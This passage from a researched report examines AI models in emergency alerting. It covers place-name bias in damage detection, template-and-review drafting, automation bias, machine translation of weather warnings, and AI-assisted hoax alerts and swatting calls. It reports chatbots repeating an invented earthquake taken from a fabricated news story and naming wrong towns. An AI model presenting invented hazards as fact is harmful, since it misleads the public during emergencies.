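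Leaving out the name is the easiest remedy. It brings false reports back to 7.4% but lowers the detection rate for real damage by about four percentage points. However, models can still guess the location from the picture. On images from countries without a recent major war, open-weight models reported damage in 19.3% of answers when they guessed a conflict-affected country, and in 6.9% when they did not. This evidence is weaker because something in a picture could prompt both the guess and the report of damage.

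### From damage reports to rescue teams

Chen and colleagues also asked the models where to send help. For a single intact site, models sent a team 7.8 percentage points more often when the request used the name of a place known for its disaster than when it used a less notable name. In another test, only one search-and-rescue team was available, so the models had to choose between a site with damage and one without. They picked the intact site 10.6 points more often if it had the famous name and the damaged one did not.

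These simulations did not include a human analyst, who might notice that the buildings were standing. The analyst would also have to find the damaged site that the model had missed, which would be harder if they looked mainly at sites the model had reported.

The researchers tried several remedies for the effect of naming both the place and the date, which added 14.5 percentage points to false reports in this part of the study:

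| Remedy | Points still added to false reports | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to rely only on the image | 3.3 | Detects 21.3 points less real damage |
| Withhold damage reports with stated confidence below 95 out of 100 | 4.0 | Detects 20.8 points less real damage and leaves 26.2% of cases unanswered |
| Supply the true share of damaged buildings | 6.6 | Nobody has this figure during a disaster |
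| Supply an estimate from SKAI, a damage-detection program | 8.2 | Requires separate software |
| Take a majority vote of all 27 models | 12.3 | Requires 27 models and barely helps |
| Withhold answers that change when the place is named | 0 | Leaves 16.5% of cases unanswered |

Withholding answers that change may be the most useful of these if people can review the unanswered cases, because it identifies the pictures that need a second look. Its zero follows automatically from removing those answers and doesn't show that the remaining ones are right. Further training on satellite images did not reliably help. One specialised model, GeoChat, was about six times as sensitive to place names as the general model it was built from.

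The percentages don't carry over to alerts. A written warning usually states the hazard, so a model has less reason to rely on memory than when it interprets a blurry image of a roof. But almost every request for an alert includes a place and a date, so a model asked about a storm near New Orleans might be influenced by what it has read about Hurricane Katrina. It might describe the same storm more mildly for a town with no famous disaster. Nobody has tested this by swapping the place names in otherwise identical weather alerts.

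Chatbots can repeat invented disasters from fabricated news stories as well as make them up from memory. Stanley, Wardle and McBride, in *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, asked chatbots about a real magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Malibu, California, in September 2024. When they gave its date and magnitude, the answers were accurate. When they asked only what people could learn from "the Malibu earthquake", ChatGPT described a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in March 2024 that had damaged Malibu Pier. ChatGPT had taken this earthquake, which never happened, from a fabricated news story. Claude said it didn't have enough information to answer. More detail in the question helped in this case because it led to the right event.

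### Do models lean towards alarm or calm?

Other measurements from 2026 don't show a general tendency in either direction. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested six large models on images from wildfire cameras. The models detected only 51–64% of the smoke but raised few false alarms. *SmokeBench* (2025) had already found that similar models fail to detect smoke when it is small or at an early stage, when a warning would be most useful.

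In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), two small models had to judge from images of construction sites whether a worker was dangerously close to an excavator. One called most of the safe scenes hazardous. The other called every scene hazardous, so it never missed a danger but was useless as an alarm.

| Task | Real cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Building damage, no place named, 27 models | 31.5% | 7.4% |
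| Wildfire smoke, six models | 36–49% | 0–2.4% |
| Worker near an excavator, Qwen2.5-VL | 15.5% | 74.1% |
| Worker near an excavator, InternVL3.5 | 0% | 100% |

A model's estimate of how common a danger is may explain part of the variation. Zhao and colleagues also asked models to predict fires from a set of cases in which 34% were positive, without giving them that figure. One model predicted a fire in only 4% of cases and another in 6%. When the researchers supplied the figure, those rates rose to 25% and 17%. A real warning system has the opposite problem, predicting danger too often, if its designers test it on a collection full of disasters and then use it on ordinary days.

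Text-based tests are no more consistent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots recognised most psychiatric emergencies but often treated less urgent cases as more serious than they were. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, reports the opposite error for air-quality and other sensor readings. Five models reliably flagged a single reading above its limit, but usually classified a room as safe when several readings were just below their limits. The evidence for this is weak, because the scoring was strict and the models were mostly old. Many of the expected warnings also relied on a formula that applies only to substances with similar effects on the body, which may not be true of all the gases and particles in the test.

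The closest thing to a broad test of weather warnings is the set of 600 questions in *SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The questions cover American weather in 2021, including tornadoes and tropical systems, and some ask the model to decide on a warning or write one. The best system scored 0.443 out of 1 across the individual tasks, using relatively small models. That score combines warning decisions with other tasks, such as estimating property damage and the location of recovery centres. It doesn't include a separate false-alarm rate, so it can't show whether the systems would have warned too many people or too few.

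## Which safeguards keep machine-drafted alerts accurate and usable?

Many of a model's worst errors are about things it can't reliably determine, such as which town is at risk or whether a cellar is safe. The most promising safeguard is to leave it fewer decisions. People or ordinary software supply the facts, a template supplies most of the words, and a person approves the alert before it goes out. Some evidence supports each part of this process, but nobody appears to have tested the whole process on real alerts.

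### One evacuation message in six steps

Suppose that a hurricane will reach Heron County, an invented county on the Gulf coast, on Friday morning. On Wednesday afternoon the county decides to evacuate Zone A, the low ground south of Route 9. The finished message has 283 characters, well within the limit of 360:

> Heron County Emergency Management: A HURRICANE will arrive Friday morning. A storm surge of 6 to 9 feet could drown people in Zone A, south of Route 9. LEAVE Zone A by noon Thursday. Go to the shelter at Heron High School or stay with someone north of Route 9. If you need a ride, call 555-0142.

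Software first copies the hazard and surge height from the National Weather Service's alert into a form. The emergency manager picks the zone from the county's map and the action from a list the county agreed on before the season, then enters the deadline and an open shelter. These values go into a template. A language model may shorten a value to fit, but it can't add a sentence. After automatic checks, a person approves the message and the county sends it through IPAWS, the federal alert gateway. Someone stays ready to send a correction if the message is wrong.

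| Step | What it can catch | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified fields | Invented streets, casualties or advice | A wrong entry, such as Zone B for Zone A | Indirect: Gonella and colleagues found weaker advice when a model had no official guidance |
| Fixed template | Added drama, vague instructions | Situations that its writers did not foresee | Tests of what people understood and believed, not of what they did |
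| Automatic checks | Excess length, blank fields, unknown places, expired alerts | Bad advice in good English | Strong for counting characters, poor for judging prose |
| Human approval | An order that makes no sense locally | Plausible errors, especially in a hurry | Studies of other professions |
| Sending | Unauthorised senders | A false message from an authorised one | The false alerts in Hawaii and Los Angeles |
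| Correction | Harm that would continue after a mistake | Harm already done | Message tests for three hazards |

### Facts and templates

The protective action field is probably the most useful. Even a model that had FEMA's advice suggested a storm cellar to people facing a storm surge, so having software copy one approved sentence whole is safer than having a model search a longer text for the right one.

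A tired manager can click the wrong option, so information marked "verified" may still be wrong. If the manager chooses Zone B by mistake, the template will state the error clearly, and every later step may treat it as fact.

American phone alerts are moving towards fixed templates. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025) requires carriers to support templates for 18 kinds of alert, in English, 13 other written languages and American Sign Language. In the written versions, officials can fill in the agency's name, the location, the time and a web address, but the hazard description and advice stay fixed. Carriers have until 12 June 2028 to comply, according to the Southeast ADA Center. Officials don't have to use the templates, and the FCC agreed with a commenter, Art Botterell, that templates should "aid the alert originator, but never replace her".

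Writing alert templates in advance leaves time to debate the wording. The FCC changed "flying debris" to "flying objects" and replaced a warning about "the calm of the hurricane eye" with "Do NOT go outside if the wind calms!" It also removed the time field from the template for 911 outages, because many officials don't know when service will return. A language model that had to fill in that field might well have supplied a time anyway.

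The drawback is that a fixed text won't fit every place. The city of Berkeley objected that the fire template advises people to evacuate, while in California an "evacuation warning" means prepare to evacuate. The FCC replied that California's definition also tells people who need extra time, or who have pets or livestock, to leave now. Both readings are fair, which is a good reason for local officials to review a template before they need it.

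None of the 18 templates orders an evacuation ahead of a hurricane. The FCC considered general templates for evacuating and sheltering but rejected them, partly because people are less likely to act on an instruction that doesn't describe the threat. It also mentioned the risk of panic, for which there is less evidence. Heron County therefore has to write its own template, preferably in the spring.

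A template this rigid may not need a language model, since ordinary software can put "Zone A" in a blank. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a paper on app notifications in general, argues that when a message only has to state one clear fact, a model adds cost, delay and variation without improving quality. The paper offers this as an argument and does not test it on warnings, but it seems right for this step. A model would be more useful earlier, for turning hurried notes into proposed entries for the form or flagging that nobody has set a deadline.

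### What software can check

Software can count characters, prevent the user from continuing while a field is blank, and confirm that the fixed words are unchanged. These checks are simple, but many alerting programs lack even basic help with content. Sutton told Congress that the software's vendors had not routinely built in the latest research on messages, and that FEMA did not require them to. She recommended mandatory prompts for missing elements, which she expects to help even if some officials ignore them.

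Software has to check place names against both a list of real towns and the alert's boundary on the map. The list would have stopped "Orangeotild" from appearing on the Idaho wind map, but it would miss a real town in the wrong place, such as the Rockport that a model substituted for Columbia, Mississippi. Comparing each name with the boundary would catch that error, and the same comparison could reject a shelter inside the evacuation zone. A check that the boundary exists would have caught the fault that sent one neighbourhood's evacuation warning to the whole of Los Angeles County.

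The last automatic check compares the draft with the official record. For Heron County, it confirms that the hurricane warning is still active and isn't a test message, and that the zone matches the signed evacuation order. If the manager had clicked Zone B by mistake, this check would be the most likely to catch the error, provided someone else wrote the order.

Software is much worse at judging free text than separate fields. Fadurudeen found that word matching missed most cases of false reassurance. Checks should therefore run on the fields wherever possible, before they become sentences.

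### Can the reviewer tell?

Most proposals for AI-drafted alerts rely on a person to approve the text, which helps only if the person checks it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for other evidence. Researchers have measured it mainly in aviation and medicine.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that pointed out most of the important events. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it missed only 3% of those events. An automatic checker for alerts could have the same effect if reviewers assume that anything it doesn't flag is fine.

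People also accept suggestions that are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
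| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Other studies have found a smaller effect. *Automation Bias*, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Reading an alert is easier than reading a mammogram in some ways. A manager who has lived in Heron County for 20 years will probably notice the wrong school, whatever the software suggests, and can check the zone, the deadline, the telephone number and whether Route 9 is open. Someone without meteorological training will find it much harder to judge whether the surge should be 6 feet or 12, or whether a hurricane can have a "sting jet", the detail in the inaccurate graphic that an Alabama manager made with a chatbot. Mellen quotes Claire Wardle,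 who studies misinformation at Cornell University, as saying that people who haven't learned to look for invented names won't realise they are making a mistake. Rereading the draft won't help with the weather facts, so the manager should compare it with the forecaster's text or phone the forecast office.

Rare errors make careful review harder. If one draft in 200 contains wrong advice, as in Gonella and colleagues' good messages, a county that sends ten alerts a year might not see one for 20 years. By then the reviewer would have good reason to trust the drafts. A county could plant mistakes in its practice drafts to keep reviewers in the habit of looking and to measure how many mistakes they miss.

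The time available for checking also depends on how urgent the alert is. Heron County can spend 15 minutes checking an order that gives people most of a day to leave, but a tornado warning may give people only 15 minutes in total. Someone has to review the text of such an urgent warning in advance, which is another reason to use a fixed template.

A second reviewer would have been useful in Hawaii in 2018, where one officer could send a missile alert alone. But two people who read the same fluent draft may make the same mistake. It would probably be better if the second person entered the zone and deadline separately, without seeing the draft, and the software compared the two sets of entries. This method is untested for alerts, and a small county may not have a second person available at 3 a.m.

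### How the National Weather Service checks translations

The largest official use of AI on American warnings is in translation. The National Weather Service had translated forecasts and warnings into Spanish by hand for 30 years, according to its parent agency, NOAA (2023). It now uses models from the company LILT, adapted to the language of weather. Thirty-one forecast offices deliver warnings in up to 12 languages, according to *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026). The National Hurricane Center has issued AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 season.

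A translated alert can be correct word for word and still fail to convey its meaning. In 1987 a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, and killed or injured 151 of its 183 residents. *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026) reports that a Spanish-language radio station had broadcast the warning, but that its literal translation did not convey what "warning" means in English. Nobody knows how many people a better translation would have saved from a tornado that strong.

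The service began with a pilot in Puerto Rico. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how forecasters in San Juan edited the model's draft of each hurricane product and then had an hour to review it before publication. The software stored the sentences they approved and reused them word for word when the same English sentence came up again. Translating a public hurricane advisory had taken 45 minutes to an hour, but by 2023 it took five to seven minutes.

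LILT's accuracy score for these advisories rose from an estimated 65% before the pilot to 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023. The score measures how often the model predicted the words the human editors chose, so it doesn't mean that 99% of translated warnings are correct. It also comes from routine tropical products that the same forecasters had been correcting for months.

Human editors can also miss wording that some readers won't recognise. The San Juan forecasters had always translated "thunderstorm" as "tronada", a word that Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognise. After consulting bilingual staff from several backgrounds, the service switched to "tormenta" or "tormenta eléctrica". It also removed more than 9,000 inconsistent or outdated items from the roughly 44,000 sentences of old translations it used for training.

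Urgent warnings, by contrast, are published without a person checking the translation. According to the National Weather Service's page *About NWS Product Translations*, an office issues the English text, the models translate it automatically, and the translation appears in near real time. The service is aware of the risk. *Fine-tuning AI Language Translation Models for NWS Applications*, a conference abstract on the project, warns that a mistranslation could lead people to take the wrong action and be injured or killed.

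LILT's accuracy score isn't available for these unreviewed translations, because there are no human edits to compare them with. Instead, a separate model translates each one back into English, and software compares the result with the original. A missing sentence should show up this way, even if the translation reads smoothly. But the comparison can also mislead, as happened when Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues tried it on the phrase "Tropical Weather Outlook":

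| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the preferred human translation? | Yes | No |
| Translated back into English | "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" | "Tropical weather forecast" |
| BLEU, shared runs of words (good: above 50) | 6.6 | 0 |
| COMET, similarity of meaning (good: above 0.7) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| TER, edits per 100 words (good: below 30) | 200 | 33 |

The Spanish matched the human translation exactly, yet the French version, which turned an outlook into a forecast, scored better on two of these three measures. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose the phrase to illustrate how the measures behave, and they note that very short texts get artificially low BLEU scores. The scores are probably more useful for finding which kinds of warning need more training than for deciding whether one tornado warning is safe to publish.

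Readers can also rate each translation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a human reviewer corrects those with negative ratings. This can improve later warnings, but a tornado will usually have passed before the reviewer sees the rating. A disclaimer states that translations may contain errors and omissions and that the English text is the authorised version. This doesn't help people who can't read English, who are also the least able to notice that a sentence is missing. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues don't report an overall error rate for the unreviewed warnings, and they leave the analysis of public ratings for later.

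Other companies' software can also spoil a good translation. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated one of the Hurricane Center's Spanish posts into English for some users and turned the correct Spanish term for "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness".

The FCC has taken the opposite approach for phones. It rejected machine translation and had professional translators prepare the templates, which native speakers then reviewed. The place and time will stay as the sender typed them, and the English version will appear below the translation. The two agencies' positions conflict less than they seem to, because people choose to visit a website, while a phone alert is sent to them unrequested and is often the only warning they have seen. But the FCC's approach covers only messages that have a template. There is none for evacuations, so unless the FCC adds one, Heron County's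 Vietnamese speakers won't get the evacuation order in Vietnamese on their phones through this system.

### Drafting tools and the people who sell them

According to Bittle, hundreds of companies market AI tools to emergency managers for tasks ranging from assessing flood damage to coordinating supplies. Much of the encouraging evidence about using AI to draft alerts comes from people who have products to sell.

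The consulting firm Guidehouse tested a publicly available model on writing alerts for St. Mary's County, Maryland. It gave the model federal data on local hazards, advice from the Warning Lexicon (the collection of ready-made alert wording) and the length limits for phones and broadcasts. Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI in aiding with emergency alerts and warnings* reports that the model produced complete messages within seconds and kept to the limits. When someone requested a volcano alert, the model flagged the request as possibly invalid. A native speaker judged its Spanish about 98% accurate.

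These results are plausible, but Guidehouse doesn't give the number of messages or compare them with what a trained person would write. The volcano is also an easy test, because almost anyone would question an eruption in Maryland. A more useful test would be whether the model flags a flood alert that names the wrong side of the river.

Snair and colleagues also describe building research on warnings into a drafting tool. Mueller and Mullen introduce Snair as the entrepreneur behind Preppr.ai in *Artificial intelligence for crisis planning and support*, on their crisis management podcast. The article acknowledges concerns about accuracy, context and cultural sensitivity. It adds that emergency managers become much more willing to adopt AI after trying it. That may be true, but their growing confidence could also be a sign of automation bias.

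Texas Connect reports that the city of Austin has paid University of Texas researchers to develop a chatbot that gives residents emergency guidance in many languages. If the chatbot answers residents directly, nobody will approve each answer, so its safety will depend on its official data and on what its designers allow it to write.

Official guidance gives agencies little help in checking a model's draft. FEMA's rule makes the sender solely responsible for a phone alert's text, presumably even when a model wrote it. John Sokich, who worked at the National Weather Service for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products, and he thought that leaving the label off the Idaho map was an oversight. A label would have warned readers that the map was experimental, but it would not have removed the name "Whata Bod" from the map.

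### Correcting an alert and ending it

A county should write its correction before it sends the alert, to avoid a delay like the 38 minutes in Hawaii. With a template, Heron County would only have to replace the field that was wrong. If the alert had named the wrong school, the correction could read:

> Heron County Emergency Management: CORRECTION. The shelter is at Heron HIGH School, not Heron Middle School. The order to leave Zone A by noon Thursday has NOT changed.

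Without the last sentence, some people might take the correction for a cancellation and stay at home. The correction should also go to every phone and channel that carried the mistake, which the software can ensure by reusing the original list and map.

Ending an alert requires different words. *The Post-Alert Lexicon* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made wording for announcing the end of 45 kinds of hazard and of searches for missing people. The researchers studied the follow-up messages that American authorities sent to phones between 2012 and 2022, then tested alternatives on the public for a wildfire, an earthquake and a bomb threat. When messages explained how the danger had ended and what people could do next, people understood them better than the usual "all clear", were more likely to see that the message applied to them, and found it easier to decide what to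 do. These messages also increased trust in the sender.

Following that advice, Heron County might send this on Saturday:

> Heron County Emergency Management: Flooding in Zone A has ended and Route 9 is open. You may return home now. Stay away from fallen power lines.

"All clear" could mean that the hurricane had turned away, that the water had gone down or that the roads were safe, and a family in a shelter needs to know which. None of the three tests involved a hurricane, where the wind, water and road closures may end on different days. Sutton and colleagues also both wrote and tested the Lexicon. Still, the advice is easy to follow and seems unlikely to cause serious harm.

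The Lexicon's wording is for a danger that has passed, but after a false alarm like the one in the United Arab Emirates, the message has to say that there was never any danger. The FCC was still considering an all-clear template when it published its rule.

### Is the model worth having?

The best argument for drafting help is that few of the alerts local officials write are complete. But a form that requires a source and a time could fix much of that without a model. The Message Design Dashboard is software of this kind, and Sutton's team found that emergency managers' knowledge and skills improved significantly after training with it.

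Translation is a better reason to use a model, since few counties employ a Vietnamese speaker and a model can save most of an hour even when a person edits its work. Another is that the facts at the start of an emergency are scattered across phone calls, radio traffic and three people's notes. A model that finds the street names and puts them in the form could save several minutes, and the manager could compare each entry with its source. The manager would still have to look for streets that the model had missed, and the students in the flight simulator did badly at this kind of check.

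The case for keeping models out is strongest for the final text of an alert. A mistake there reaches everyone at once, a hurried reviewer may not notice it, and a template would have produced an acceptable message anyway. Rare emergencies seem to be the exception because no one has written templates for them, but a model's advice is also likely to be worst in those emergencies.

Prewritten advice may cover rare hazards better than it seems. A leaking chemical tank is rare in any one county, but the Warning Lexicon already has advice for it, along with 47 other hazards. Nobody can write in advance which streets are downwind or how long people have to get indoors, so those facts should come from the fire chief, not from a language model.

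## What limits the harm from deliberately fabricated alerts?

The main limits on hoaxers are that they can't easily get into official channels and usually have few followers, and a fluent language model changes neither. Safeguards on official drafting tools don't stop them, because someone who fabricates a warning skips the form, the template and the reviewer. Chatbot refusals, public education and restrictions on social media may also help, but the evidence for them is weaker.

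### What a model adds to a hoax

Bad writing used to give many hoaxes away. A language model can correct a hoax's spelling, imitate the dry style of a government notice, translate the message, and add the names of local roads and schools. It can also produce a hundred versions for about the same effort as one.

A fake advisory attributed to Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves announced statewide restrictions on trail rides, bonfires and other large outdoor events. Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* describes an AI-generated document with state seals, agency identifiers and a fabricated signature. The account is second-hand, and the advisory announced rules rather than a danger, but a false evacuation order could look just as official.

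Local detail makes a fake alert harder to spot. People believe a true warning more readily when it names a source, a street and a deadline, but a model can put all three into a false one, so an alert can score five out of five for completeness and still be invented. Translation may matter even more. Many American counties can't write their own warnings in Vietnamese, for example, so a Vietnamese speaker has little official text to compare with a fake.

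Still, many hoaxes don't require a language model. In August 2026, people shared a video that supposedly showed a real alert about an alien invasion. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to a 2024 prank in which a young man fooled his mother by playing a fictional alert from YouTube on the family television.

Writing well also doesn't give a hoaxer access to the federal alert gateway or a television station's audience. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person) in which Ukraine's president urged surrender, and a fake announcement of martial law by Vladimir Putin in 2023. The first appeared after someone hacked a Ukrainian news website, and the second aired in border regions after hackers broke into broadcasts, so both hoaxes reached their audiences through break-ins. AI systems that are good at breaking into computers could make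 this easier, which is a reason to secure the channels regardless of how well the hoaxes are written.

### A blackout announced for 17 November

A hoax in November 2026 shows how real events can make a fake more believable. In September, FEMA and the FCC had announced that they would test the national broadcast alert system on 17 November. Then Microsoft's services failed for parts of three days, and on 13 November the aviation authority halted all American flights because of an equipment fault.

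On 14 November a TikTok account posted a video of President Trump apparently announcing a 90-day nationwide blackout. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at PolitiFact found the original footage, which came from a news conference on 9 November. Trump had not announced a blackout. The account used the clip to promote buying cryptocurrency before the supposed blackout. Another post, in Spanish, said the blackout had already begun. Fact-checkers at Snopes found similar videos of Trump on Facebook and Instagram.

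People can easily overestimate the effect of such posts. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, quotes Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies these beliefs, as saying, "Your average conspiracy theory dies on the vine." Uscinski cautions against treating viral posts as evidence that many people believe them. There is no estimate of how many people stocked up on food because of the video. Watford describes the footage only as manipulated, which could mean a generated voice or much cruder editing.

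### False calls and responders' time

Officials have to spend time answering rumours, though most of the evidence for this isn't about fabricated alerts. *The Role of AI in Meeting a Great Emergency Management Challenge* (Yeung and Clark-Ginsberg, 2024) says that after Hurricane Helene police and government agencies had to devote "precious time" to conspiracy theories, including one that bulldozers had covered up dead bodies. Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) argues that such rumours are slowing disaster relief. After the 2023 fires on Maui, for example, some accounts alleged that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, which gave anyone who believed it a reason not to apply.

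The closest case with data is swatting, in which someone makes a hoax call about a violent crime so that armed police rush to a home, school or workplace. Diaz (2026) reports in NPR's *AI is making it harder to detect fake emergency calls* that people are using AI to make these calls more believable. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) gives figures from a survey of 766 emergency communications workers: 641 had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the past year, 65 had dealt with none, and 60 couldn't tell, partly because of old record-keeping software.

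Of those with incidents, 473 reported one to five, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. Together they reported at least 1,821 incidents, counting the lowest number in each band.

The survey is less clear about how common AI-generated voices were. The alliance counts 262 "instances", which would be at most 14% of the incidents if each instance was one call. But nearby figures, such as 549 for faked caller numbers, count respondents. If 262 does too, about a third of respondents had encountered an AI voice. Call-takers recognised the voices by a robotic tone, flat rhythm or odd phrasing, so they would have missed the best imitations and may have mistaken some recordings for AI.

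The respondents were volunteers, and Motorola Solutions, which runs the alliance, sells software to emergency call centres. The survey is good evidence that swatting often diverts responders, but it counts incidents rather than hours and doesn't show how much of the lost time is due to AI. Synthetic voices aren't new to these hoaxes. The AI Incident Database's *Synthesized Voices Were Reportedly Used by Torswats to Sell Swatting Calls* describes an earlier seller of false emergency calls, some of which led to lockdowns or armed responses.

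A swatting call also differs from a fabricated alert because it has to convince only one call-taker, who is expected to treat it as real until someone proves otherwise. The public can ignore a fabricated alert, which takes up responders' time only if enough people phone in or officials have to deny it. The survey's figures therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of fabricated alerts.

In Lawrence, Kansas, in November 2025, a caller persuaded a woman that someone was threatening her mother with a gun, and she heard what sounded like her mother's voice in the background. She called 911. Police tracked the mother's phone and pulled over a car before they learned that the call was an AI scam, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025).

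The alliance recommends that call centres arrange contacts in advance at schools and large companies, so that someone there can say whether there is a gunman. This seems sensible if the call-taker checks while police are already on their way. In a real shooting, more people would die if the call-taker waited for an answer before sending anyone.

### Authenticating the sender

Authentication is the strongest defence for official channels, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the text is. IPAWS, the federal gateway, uses digital signatures. The sender's software uses a secret key to produce a code from the message, and the gateway checks the code with the matching public key. If someone changes the message or signs it with the wrong key, the check fails.

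The older broadcast chain, in which stations repeat one another's alerts, is more exposed to fabricated alerts. The tones at the start of a broadcast alert carry data that operate other stations' equipment (FCC, 2019), so false tones can spread a false alert or block a real one. The FCC's proposal to make stations authenticate alerts would address this weakness.

Authentication can't show that a message is true, so even a perfect signature check would have let through the false alerts in Hawaii and Los Angeles. It also doesn't help someone who sees a screenshot of an alert on Facebook.

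For images, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends content credentials, which are signed records of when someone took a picture, edited it or generated it with AI. Agencies could publish signed images and platforms could display the credentials prominently, though few do. For now, a missing credential would be weak evidence that an image is fake, since most genuine photographs don't have one.

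### What model companies can refuse

The large model companies generally forbid using their products for deception or impersonation, and they train their models to refuse some requests. These rules are hard to apply to fabricated alerts because an emergency manager planning an exercise, a novelist and a hoaxer may all ask for an evacuation order for a fire that doesn't exist, and the model gets no information about what they do with it. Refusing all three would mostly inconvenience the emergency manager, because the hoaxer can write a few sentences without a model.

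Nobody appears to have published how often language models refuse to fabricate alerts. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, wrote the deliberately flawed warnings for Gonella and colleagues' study in bulk. Because the purpose was legitimate and the model dates from 2024, this doesn't show how a current chatbot would answer an obvious hoaxer.

Company rules also bind only the company's customers. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model and run it where no provider can see the requests or close the account. Refusals probably deter casual hoaxers and few others. Refusing to clone the voices of named officials may work better, because cloned voices have fewer honest uses than a paragraph of text.

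### Slowing posts in a crisis

Social media companies can change what people see, regardless of which model wrote it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposes a "crisis mode" that would slow the spread of posts containing hazard keywords in the affected region, put official alerts at the top of searches and feeds, and require an extra click to repost unverified material. Moderators would prioritize posts that spread past a set threshold and, if a post was false, notify people who had already seen it.

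The case for acting early is fairly good. The article cites a 2018 MIT study in which false news on Twitter reached people up to six times faster than accurate reports, and adds that engagement with a viral post can halve in under two hours. The study covered news stories and predates today's chatbots, so it is evidence of the problem but doesn't show how well a crisis mode would work. User-written notes and information panels seem to reduce the sharing of misinformation, but they often arrive too late to help in an emergency.

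The main objection is that a filter would also slow true reports. Posts from people on the scene have helped responders find stranded people and map damage, according to the same article. If a filter slowed every post about floods near a bridge, it would also slow the first unverified post saying that the bridge had washed out, which may be the only warning drivers have for the next 20 minutes. Putting official alerts at the top of the feed would be a better first step because it suppresses no posts, although it helps only once an official alert exists.

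Platforms could also stop paying for unverified posts that spread quickly during a crisis. That would remove one motive for inventing disasters, but not the motive of the account behind the Trump video, which was promoting cryptocurrency.

Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) covers a more specific measure, which TikTok introduced six days after that video appeared. Such a tool might catch a fake video of a president, but it is less likely to help with a text notice or a fake video of a little-known county emergency manager.

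### Preparing people to doubt

Officials can also tell people about common fakes before they appear, which researchers call prebunking. Before hurricane season, for instance, an agency might show residents exaggerated damage footage and invented official warnings so that they recognise similar fakes later. The idea is plausible, but teaching people where official alerts appear should help for longer than teaching them to look for signs of AI, which will become less useful as the fakes improve.

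Too much suspicion of alerts could do more harm than the fakes. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for how awareness of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence. In an emergency, that awareness could make people hesitate to act on a real warning.

Suppose that 10,000 people receive 20 real alerts and one fake in a year (all figures here are invented). A campaign lowers the share who believe the fake from 40% to 20%, but also lowers the share who believe each real alert from 90% to 88%. It saves 2,000 people from being fooled but adds 4,000 occasions on which someone disbelieves a real alert. The campaign is worthwhile only if believing the fake does more than twice as much harm as disbelieving a real alert. That might be true of a fake that sends people towards a fire, but probably not of one that leads them to buy too much bottled water.

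Plain advance notice also has limits. FEMA announced the November test two months ahead, but some people still took it as a sign of the coming blackout.

### Denying a fake quickly

FEMA denied the blackout rumour on Monday 16 November, two days after the Trump video and one day before the test. In a Facebook post, it joked about fan theories and added that "there is no secret emergency happening here". *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test* (James, 2026) also reports that the test would interrupt television and radio for about a minute, would identify itself as a test, and would not go to mobile phones. These details are useful because people could check them the next afternoon.

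The denial took two days, which is slow for a viral post, but it still came before the rumoured date of the blackout. Officials would have only minutes to deny a fake tsunami warning.

Vice President JD Vance's denial was less clear. He told Fox News that people didn't need to build bunkers or rush to stockpile food, but added that "you have to be prepared for everything". That is reasonable advice on an ordinary day, but someone who already expected a blackout could take it as a hint. Mississippi's public safety department was more specific about the fake advisory. According to Bureau of AI, the department said the document had no legal force, asked people not to share it or scan its QR code, and directed them to official state channels.

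No one has measured how many people either denial convinced. The slow correction in Hawaii suggests using the widest channel available, but a phone alert denying a Facebook hoax would introduce it to thousands of people who had never heard of it. If Uscinski is right that most such claims fade on their own, officials should probably save broad denials for fakes that are prompting calls or could send people into danger, and answer the rest where they appeared.

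### What the law covers

American rules restrict the sounds of false alerts much more tightly than their words. The FCC bans transmitting the tones of a broadcast or phone alert, or an imitation that an average listener could mistake for them, except in a real emergency, an authorised test or a suitable public service announcement. The ban doesn't cover ordinary sirens. CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, still listed the ban on false broadcast signals in February 2026.

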